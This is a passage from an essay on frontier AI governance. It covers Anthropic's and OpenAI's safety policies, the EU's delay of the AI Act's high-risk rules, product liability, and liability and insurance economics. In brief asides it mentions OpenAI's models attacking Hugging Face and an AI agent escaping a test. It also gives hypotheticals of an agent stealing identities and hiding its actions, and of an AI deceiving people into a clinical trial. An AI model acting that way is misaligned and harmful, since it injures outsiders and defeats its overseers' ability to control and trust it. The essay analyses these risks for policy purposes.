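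The other difficulties would have remained. Someone would have had to decide whether a factor of 1.97 was close enough to 2. An independent evaluator would have had less reason than the company to choose the convenient answer, but would have faced the same inconclusive tests. And if the law had demanded security that nobody could achieve, developers would have pressed the government to relax the requirement, probably with the same arguments Anthropic used.

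An American rule would also not have bound Chinese developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A domestic rule could therefore have supported a pause of some months, but a pause of several years would probably have needed an international agreement.

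The rules that existed in February 2026 were too weak to test this. SB 53 lets large developers rewrite the frameworks it requires them to follow. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but the companies make the initial judgement themselves.

### Other developers, and the problem of timing

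OpenAI had moved in a similar direction ten months earlier. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

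Such clauses are understandable for each company, but they make each company's policy depend on what the others do. If one developer lowers its safeguards, another may treat that as permission to lower its own, and a third may point to both. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards could instead help raise them, but it applies only where the cost is similar. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adopting its reports and roadmap.

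Developers' average score for openness also fell in 2025. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their models, gave an average of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, which explains part of the fall. The index measures disclosure about matters such as training data and computing power, so it cannot show that developers took fewer precautions against catastrophe.

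The timing suggests that the change of government in January 2025 doesn't explain all of this. Anthropic broadened its exception for reckless rivals in October 2024, before Trump won the election. Thomas says that staff were already discussing something like version 3.0 in January 2025, when the new administration had barely begun. OpenAI added its clause a few months later, but by then companies also faced stronger competition and had more capable models.

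The old commitment was also becoming harder to keep for technical reasons. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed one of the old thresholds for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out. The company might have changed the policy around that time under any government.

New regulation could even have contributed, because SB 53 had made published frameworks enforceable the previous month, which gave companies a reason to promise less. But Anthropic publishes a separate document to comply with such laws, and it has not cited enforceability as a reason. The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that politics played a part, but with only one company and so many changes at once, it is not enough to establish how large that part was.

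### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic later slowed down, though no law required it to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

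At the same time, the company paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. When a model advances the frontier, the company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using it to help develop more capable ones.

Giving up six weeks is good evidence against the view that developers take only the precautions the law demands. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and a company that cared only about speed would not have given up that time.

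The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 14-day delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model behind that figure slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small largely because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed. The group estimates that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up while AI research became automated, setting back the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

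These forecasts rest on a model of how AI will develop, and they measure only one benefit of the delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the world may be safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon. But the estimate also suggests that the company gave up less technical progress than it would have by pausing all its work for six weeks, so the decision is weaker evidence of what it would sacrifice in a harder case.

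The decision also came when stricter rules looked more likely. Lotz notes that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and had told investors that month that it had met its own threshold for AI research. Concern about its models, public pressure and the prospect of regulation all favored the decision, and each could have contributed to it.

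The delay does not restore the old promise, because Anthropic chose when to slow down and can choose when to resume, whereas the 2023 policy was supposed to set those terms in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz said in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. Six weeks without pretraining, while other research continues, probably does not meet that standard.

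Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, suggests that the law should require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which it describes as a first step and may extend. For now, the wait he proposes is at least four times as long as the company's, which gives a rough idea of how much competition still keeps it from being more cautious.

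## The European Union's delay of its high-risk rules

Anthropic could withdraw its commitment to pause because no law required it. The European Union (EU) put many safety duties into law through the AI Act of 2024, but in July 2026 legislators postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, six days before the first companies were due to comply. Most of the companies affected make or use AI for a particular purpose, such as choosing whom to interview for a job. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models stayed in force.

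### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

An AI system can count as high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. AI in a product, such as a surgical robot, is high-risk if the product's safety depends on it and EU law already requires an outside assessment of the product.

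Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. A company that sells CV-sorting software, for instance, must identify and reduce the risks to applicants for as long as the software is in use. It must check that its training data are relevant and representative, and look for biases in them. The software must log its activity automatically so that someone can later trace a questionable rejection, and it must let the employer's staff understand and overrule its recommendations. The company must also document all of this, meet requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity, and complete a formal assessment before selling the software. An employer that uses the software must assign competent people to oversee it.

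These duties depend on one another. Without logs, a human reviewer might not notice that the software rejects women more often than men, and without records of the training data, the provider might never find out why.

### Fixed dates instead of a condition

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that companies using AI to analyse CVs or assess loan applications would get more than an extra year. *AI Act changes*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, mentions "intense lobbying" for a delay. Under the proposal, the duties for systems on the Annex III list would have begun six months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027.

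Legislators dropped that condition. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead and took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, stand-alone systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties, AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
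| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

For some products the delay will last much longer than 16 months. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A provider that sells a single unit before the deadline may keep selling others of the same type and model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

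In the earlier example, each year without the safeguard saved the developer $2 million and exposed other people to $4 million of expected harm. If that developer launched its product in November 2027 and sold it unchanged for five years, it would save $10 million and the expected harm would reach $20 million.

The exemption also gives a company a reason to launch before December 2027, even if its product needs another month of testing. After launch, it gives the company a reason not to redesign the product. A redesign that made CV-sorting software fairer might count as a significant change and make all the duties apply. Companies that often rebuild their software will lose the exemption quickly, so it most benefits those that leave an old product unchanged.

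### What the Omnibus eased, kept and added

The EU also lightened several other duties. Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger ones the EU calls small mid-caps, may submit simplified technical documentation. Companies previously had to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to "take measures to support" such knowledge. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk, although its use is listed in Annex III, must still register it but can give less information. Machinery will follow its own safety law instead of most of the AI Act, though the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

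The Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power. With some exceptions, the Office is now the only authority that supervises AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, demand access to the system, impose fines and add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company resists. For a company with a yearly turnover of €10 billion, that would be about €1.4 million a day.

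The new ban imposes something close to the duty of reasonable care that California's governor vetoed, but for only one kind of harm. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended to make the forbidden images. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images out of an ordinary system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data and filtering the output, but leaves the choice to the provider.

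The eight older bans, on practices such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2026, banks and other companies have also had to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026). Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, says that about three weeks later the Commission asked some developers how they were complying, and that the news service MLex reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among them. The EU relaxed its rules for hiring and credit software in the same summer that it began to enforce those for frontier models.

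### The official reasons and two opposed criticisms

The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed instructions. A company that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without one, it has to decide for itself what counts as "representative" data or "appropriate" accuracy, and risks a fine if the authorities disagree.

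The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and a second that August. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The preamble also mentions competitiveness and innovation, mainly as a reason to help companies that must follow both the AI Act and older product-safety laws.

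The same preamble says the changes do not reduce "the level of protection" that the Act seeks to achieve. That is true of the Act's eventual aims, but the delay leaves people with less protection over the next year. Until December 2027, people who apply for jobs and loans have only existing legislation, which the European Commission itself still calls "insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" President Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

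The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because legislators postponed the duties she considers excessive without removing them. If she is right, companies will face nearly the same burden in December 2027 as they would have faced in August 2026. Postponing a duty is easier than repealing it, since nobody has to argue that a particular precaution is not worth the burden.

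Late standards are a good reason to postpone the formal assessment, which is hard to pass or fail fairly without them, but a weaker reason to postpone everything else. A company can keep logs and let a person overrule its software before a European standard for doing so exists, even if it later has to change the format of its logs. The EU could have started with those two duties and enforced them leniently, but it postponed all the requirements together.

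### How a delay rewards waiting

A delay affects how careful companies are even after it ends, because it changes what they expect. Suppose that in December 2026 a company selling CV-sorting software has a year to prepare for the rules. If the rules take effect on time, preparing steadily will cost €300,000 less than rushing at the end. But if the EU postpones them for another year, a company that prepared steadily will have wasted €700,000 on salaries for reviewers it did not need yet and on documents it must redo to match later standards.

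Let *q* be the chance of another postponement. Waiting is cheaper if

*q* × €700,000 > (1 − *q*) × €300,000,

which is true whenever *q* is above 30%. A company that sees a 10% chance of postponement expects to lose €200,000 by waiting, so it prepares. One that sees a 50% chance expects to save €200,000 by waiting. The numbers are invented, but the first postponement has probably raised many companies' estimates of *q*. Those that had prepared for August 2026 also saw competitors save money by doing nothing.

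These expectations can be self-fulfilling. Legislators are more likely to postpone a rule if few companies are ready for it, since enforcing it would then take many products off the market. If, for example, the chance of another delay is 10% when most companies prepare and 50% when most do not, each company's cheaper choice is to do what it expects the others to do. The rules will then probably arrive on time if companies expect each other to prepare, but a delay is much more likely if they expect each other to wait. The two competing firms faced a similar problem, but here uncertainty about what others will do also makes it uncertain whether the rules will arrive on time.

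The Commission's original proposal would have avoided some of the waste, because companies could have waited for the Commission's confirmation and then had six months to prepare. But hardly any companies would have had a reason to start earlier. Companies also send experts to the committees that write the standards, so some of the people who could influence the timetable would have worked for companies that benefited from delay. A fixed date removes this incentive to delay the standards, provided that companies believe the date will hold.

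Whether they will depends partly on what happens if the standards are late again. Deloitte's *The AI Omnibus* calls this a real possibility and says the consequences are unclear. The Commission can issue its own technical specifications instead. If it published them well before December 2027, it would remove the best excuse for a second delay, and companies would have less reason to count on one.

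The example also leaves out any benefit the company gets from the precautions themselves. If fairer software brought in €700,000 of extra business during the additional year, the company would lose nothing by preparing, even if the rules never took effect. The delay therefore most discourages precautions that protect people other than the customer. An employer will pay for software that finds good candidates, but it may never learn about the good candidates the software wrongly rejected.

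### Whether companies slowed down

There is little evidence yet on whether compliance work slowed. Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the delay as a "breather", according to Clancy. Their relief suggests that the original date would have been expensive or difficult to meet. It is unclear whether they then did less work or did the same work at a more sensible pace.

In June and July 2026, Ethisphere, which advises businesses on ethics and compliance, surveyed 134 organizations about their use of AI in that work. It urges companies to use the extra 16 months to start measuring how their AI performs, because they will not be able to reconstruct the record later. Legislators were still completing the Omnibus during the survey, so it came too early to measure how companies responded to the new dates.

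In *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, Sharma, who runs a company himself, predicts that large companies will keep asking AI suppliers for evidence of compliance before they buy, whatever the legal deadline. This is plausible, because a bank that buys a credit-scoring system in 2026 may still be using it in 2028 and will not want to replace it. Such questionnaires would preserve the documentation that buyers ask to see, but would do less to preserve testing that buyers cannot check. The coal plants in the earlier study also cut back on what could not be checked when inspectors stayed at home.

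A better test would compare the same companies before and after the delay, for example by counting the people they employed to test high-risk systems. Makers of AI for regulated products could serve as a partial comparison group, since their deadline moved by only 12 months.

### The withdrawn liability directive

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care even while a regulation is on hold. But the EU also gave up part of its plan to make AI companies easier to sue. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, as part of the same drive to simplify EU law and make the economy more competitive, according to Stanciuc.

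The proposed directive would have helped victims who sued over carelessness under national law. It would not have made companies liable for harm they had taken reasonable care to avoid. A court could have ordered a company to hand over evidence about a high-risk system that had probably caused harm. If the victim proved that the company had broken a relevant duty, and it was reasonably likely that this had influenced the AI's output, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the output unless the company showed otherwise. In countries where national law compensates people for discrimination, a rejected applicant might have used these rules to find out how the software had treated women and men.

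The duties a victim could point to under the directive included those in the AI Act. If the directive had survived, the Omnibus would have weakened it for at least 16 months, because a company cannot break a duty that does not yet apply.

### What a claimant must prove from 9 December 2026

The EU kept and extended a different liability law. Consumers have been able to claim compensation for damage from defective products since 1985, and legislators updated the rules in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether or not it comes inside a physical object.

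Liability under the directive is strict, so the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. Someone injured by a surgical robot has to prove that the robot was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that a faulty update or a missing security update can also make the manufacturer liable, as long as it still controls the software. This gives the manufacturer a reason to keep fixing a product after the sale.

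Proving a defect inside an AI model could be almost impossible for a patient, so the directive makes proof easier. If the patient makes a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, was likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can usually also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter for frontier models because even their developers understand poorly how they work.

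The delay of the AI Act's high-risk rules weakens one of these presumptions. Until August 2028, the patient cannot rely on a breach of the Act's logging or testing duties, although the rules for medical devices still apply. If the robot kept no log, the patient may also have less evidence to ask for.

### Harms that the directive leaves out

Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that sellers of AI agents are therefore liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money, and gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Discrimination and invasion of privacy alone are not grounds for a claim either. The table applies these limits to some of the high-risk systems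 whose rules the EU postponed.

| AI system | High-risk duties begin | Claim under the revised directive |
|---|---|---|
| CV-sorting software | 2 December 2027 | None for losing a job or for discrimination alone |
| Credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | None for being refused a loan |
| Safety system in a power grid | 2 December 2027 | For injury or damage to private property |
| AI in a surgical robot | 2 August 2028 | For injury |

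The directive will thus give makers of surgical robots a financial reason to prevent injuries well before their AI Act duties begin. It gives no such reason to makers of CV-sorting software, and the Omnibus has also postponed the duties that would have made them look for bias. A rejected applicant can still sue under discrimination or data protection law, but first has to suspect that the software was unfair. Providers don't yet have to keep the logs and records that might confirm that suspicion.

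Companies cannot claim under the directive, so it would not have helped Hugging Face after OpenAI's models attacked it in July 2026. The directive also covers only products that have been put on the market or into service, so it is a poor fit for accidents during a developer's own tests. Similarly, the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Lawyers could dispute at length whether an AI agent that escapes from a test has turned it into a real-world one.

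Van Sparrentak wants a new liability act that covers testing and development. In a debate on 22 October 2026, the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal of the old proposal "a big mistake". The Commission defended the withdrawal, Soares (2026) reports in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her answer is stronger for frontier models, whose developers the AI Office can now fine, than for hiring software, because she had helped to postpone the rules that cover it.

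Passing a liability law also does not guarantee that victims can use it on time. A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which countries had until 9 December 2026 to pass. Five days before that date, according to Januschewsky, the Austrian government had not sent a bill to parliament. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by defective AI may have to rely on the older rules.

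## Liability, insurance and certification when regulation is loosened

When a government loosens a safety rule, people harmed by an AI product can usually still sue, so developers may still expect claims for damages even if they no longer expect inspections. Because a legislature or an agency can weaken a rule within months, the public is safer if developers have other reasons to take care. Liability, insurance and private certification could each provide one, but all three have weaknesses, and several of these are most serious for the harms that people fear most from frontier AI.

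### Shavell's comparison

The economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), identified four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than the government does. A company that must pay for accidents will use what it knows to prevent them, while a regulator can require only the precautions it has thought of. Few people outside Uber, for instance, could have known that its test cars waited a second before braking. Frontier developers also know far more about their own models than any regulator does, though an intelligence agency may know more about who is trying to steal them.

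Regulation works better than liability when a company could do more harm than it can pay for. It also works better when victims are unlikely to sue, either because nobody can trace the harm or because each person loses too little to make suing worthwhile, as when shoppers waste $20 after reading a fake review.

Shavell points out in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed, while courts examine a company's care only after an accident. If one company in 100 has an accident, a court examines that one, while inspectors may have to check all 100. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell's encyclopedia entry *Liability for Accidents* (2008) cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

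Shavell concluded that society was broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to directly regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the same model can give one customer bad tax advice, which a court can deal with, and help another attack a power grid.

### Adding damages to the fine

Two incentives can together be enough to make a developer take a precaution, even if each is too weak alone. In the earlier example, a $2 million safeguard cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%, and the fine for leaving it out was $10 million. When the authority lost staff, the chance of detection fell to 10% and the expected fine to $1 million, so the developer dropped the safeguard.

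Now suppose that victims can also sue and recover, on average, 40% of their losses. The safeguard prevents $4 million of expected harm a year, so it saves the developer $1.6 million in expected damages. Neither the fine nor the damages would justify spending $2 million, but together they make the safeguard worth $2.6 million, so the developer keeps it. In general, the developer takes the precaution when

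*p* × *F* + *r* × *H* > *C*,

where *p*, *F* and *C* are the chance of detection, the fine and the cost as before, *r* is the share of their losses that victims recover, and *H* is the expected harm that the precaution prevents. The table shows how large *r* must be for the developer to break even on the safeguard as enforcement weakens.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Share of losses victims must recover |
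|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | 0% |
| 10% | $1 million | 25% |
| 5% | $0.5 million | 37.5% |
| 0% (rule repealed) | 0 | 50% |

If victims recover 40% of their losses, liability makes up for a large cut in inspections but not for repeal of the rule. The developer would keep the safeguard as long as the chance of detection stayed above 4%, but would drop it if the government abolished the rule. For liability to replace the rule entirely, victims would have to recover at least half of their losses.

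These figures assume strict liability, under which even careful companies pay. Most accident law instead uses negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A careful developer then pays nothing, even if an accident still happens (a 1% chance), so the safeguard saves it the full $2 million that a careless developer would expect to pay (5% of $40 million). Negligence can therefore give a company a stronger reason to buy a particular safeguard. But victims also have to prove that a reasonable developer would have bought it, which could easily push their recovery below 40%.

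### When a lower standard makes sense

The formal version of the case for using both comes from Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A company spends *x* on care, which reduces the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*). An accident does harm *h*, victims sue with probability *q*, and the company has assets *y*. Under liability alone, the company chooses *x* to minimize

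*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*).

If victims might not sue, or if the harm could exceed a company's assets, the company expects to pay for only part of the harm and spends too little on care. But a regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

Suppose that spending $1 million on care leaves a 1% chance of an accident, and that each doubling of spending halves the chance. An accident would do $100 million of harm at one developer and $900 million at another. Ideally, the first would spend $1 million and the second $3 million. A regulator that can't tell them apart does best by requiring about $2.2 million from each, for a combined total of $8.9 million in spending on care and expected harm.

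If both developers can pay in full and victims sue successfully 81% of the time, the more dangerous developer will spend $2.7 million regardless of the rule. The regulator can then lower the standard to $1 million, and the total cost falls to $8.0 million. But if victims succeed only 16% of the time, the more dangerous developer spends $1.2 million under the lower standard, and the total cost rises to $10.7 million.

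Liability can be a good reason to make a rule less demanding, as Shavell says, but only if victims can usually win in court and collect damages. When their prospects are poor enough, the ideal standard is the same as it would be without liability, and lowering it only reduces care. A government that cites liability as a reason to loosen a rule has to show that courts would hold developers responsible for most of the harm.

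### Harm that nobody pays for

Liability works worst for the largest accidents. Suppose the accident in the first example would do $10 billion of harm instead of $100 million, and the safeguard cuts its yearly chance from 0.05% to 0.01%. The safeguard still prevents $4 million of expected harm a year. But a developer with $40 million in assets can lose no more than those assets, so the safeguard saves it only $16,000 a year in expected damages, even if victims always win. A developer with $1 billion in assets saves $400,000. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay the full damages, and every developer is judgment-proof for a large enough catastrophe.

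Victims also have to show who caused the harm, and courts traditionally require proof that the defendant was more likely than not responsible. If a fraudster's message could equally have come from any of three companies' models, there is only a one-in-three chance that any given company's model wrote it, and the victim may recover nothing. All three companies then have little reason to prevent the next fraud. Even victims who know that an AI model attacked them may depend on the developer to admit that the model was its own, as OpenAI did after its models attacked Hugging Face.

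### How loosening spreads to the courts

Courts look to regulation when they decide what counts as reasonable care. Most American courts treat an unexcused breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself, according to *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2007). Compliance is only evidence of care, so a court can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. When a government repeals a rule, victims can no longer prove negligence by pointing to a breach. They have to persuade the court what a careful developer would have done, which is harder.

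Looser rules can also weaken liability by changing industry custom. In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) expects courts to ask whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built the system at all. If looser rules lead the whole industry to test less, thorough testing may no longer count as an established practice, and a developer that skips it will look less careless.

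Repealing even a mild rule can have a large effect. Suppose courts consider the $2 million safeguard reasonable care, and the developer has $38 million in assets. Without the safeguard, it expects to pay $1.9 million a year in damages (5% of $38 million), so skipping the safeguard is cheaper. Now suppose a regulation requires only a $500,000 check that reduces the chance of an accident to 4%. A developer that does only the check expects to pay $2.02 million, including damages. It does better to spend $2 million on the full safeguard, which meets the rule and frees it from liability.

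The rule requires only a quarter of the spending, but it leads the developer to spend the full amount. If the government abolishes the rule, the developer goes back to spending nothing, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 5%. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci show that such a rule can work even if it is not set precisely or fully enforced, because the threat of damages gives companies part of their reason to comply. In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak rule could make products less safe, but the model did not include a court that required more than the regulator did.

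This benefit disappears if the law makes compliance a complete defence. The developer in the example would buy the $500,000 check and do nothing more, leaving a 4% chance of an accident. A legislature that both lowers a standard and protects everyone who meets it removes both incentives.

### Weil's proposal

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that the central problem with frontier AI is a negative externality, so the law should make developers pay for the risks they impose on others. Weil accepts that existing liability law can't do this for catastrophes and proposes three changes to it.

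Weil would make AI developers strictly liable. Negligence law requires only the precautions the industry already knows, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. A developer that has to pay regardless of fault has a reason to look for better precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, for which the law already imposes strict liability.

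Weil also helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. He gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, after which the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims proved that the agent's conduct would be unlawful for a human, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

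Because a developer might not survive an uninsurable catastrophe to pay for it, Weil would charge for the risk earlier, through punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking part, causing 100 of them $100,000 of harm each. If a jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm from that risk was $2 billion. Each victim would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as compensation.

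The punitive part of that award is 200 times the compensation. As Weil acknowledges, courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples and normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of AI could seldom prove. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. Weil replies that regulators have to make a similar estimate before any system has failed and provided evidence about the danger.

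A harder problem is that dangerous systems may not fail in small ways first. If only one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to a lawsuit, a $2 billion award would make developers expect to pay only $200 million per deployment. To correct for this, a court could multiply the award by ten, following Shavell's principle for injurers who often escape liability, but few developers could pay $20 billion. Weil also concedes that developers might find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits while doing little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

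### When insurers make companies more careful

Weil's third change would require developers to carry insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless an insurer agreed to provide the cover or investors put up enough money instead.

Whether insurance preserves the incentive that liability creates depends on whether the insurer can observe the developer's precautions. With victims recovering 40% of their losses, the developer in the first example expects to pay $2 million a year in damages without the safeguard and $400,000 with it. An insurer that can see whether the safeguard is in place can charge $1.6 million less when it is, so the developer has the same incentive as before. If the insurer can't tell, the premium is the same either way. With only the $1 million expected fine to deter it, the developer then drops the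 safeguard, a loss of care that economists call moral hazard.

Compulsory insurance helps most when developers lack the assets to pay damages. If victims recover 40% because the developer has only $40 million, full cover would increase the saving from the safeguard to $4 million, provided the insurer could tell that the safeguard was in place. Compulsory insurance adds nothing if victims recover 40% because they can't prove their cases.

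*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can inspect their customers, charge careless ones more, refuse cover, or pay for safety research. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to treat compliance as a formality and hide information. Trout concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that harm outsiders, because markets give companies little reason to prevent these accidents and managers tend to be overconfident about them.

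For frontier AI, Trout recommends mandatory insurance only for catastrophic risks. Ideally, the major developers would jointly own a single specialized insurer, and the law would bar each developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Developers would then have a reason to monitor one another, because they would all share the losses from one company's disaster. A single insurer would also have no competitor willing to accept lower standards. Trout doesn't expect the market to produce such an insurer without government intervention. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

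*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under general insurance policies whose prices do not reflect it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. More than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

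Some insurers are responding by excluding AI from their policies. This doesn't necessarily make companies less careful, because a solvent company without cover has to pay for its own accidents. But it leaves victims worse off if the company can't pay. Insurers can also demand better safeguards before they agree to provide cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to spread multi-factor authentication, which protects against hackers by requiring more than a password to log in.

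### What liability does to innovation

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that lawsuits over many widely sold products probably do more harm than good. Customers avoid products with bad reputations and regulators already set safety standards, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to make manufacturers more careful, while legal costs raise prices.

The argument that lawsuits add little weakens when a government loosens its safety standards, because it rests partly on those standards. It also concerns harm to customers, not to outsiders.

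Two studies of medical technology by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo show that liability can either encourage or discourage innovation. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that patenting of medical devices fell after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The drop was mainly in fields where patients were most likely to sue. A plausible reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer devices, so limiting their liability reduces the market for those devices.

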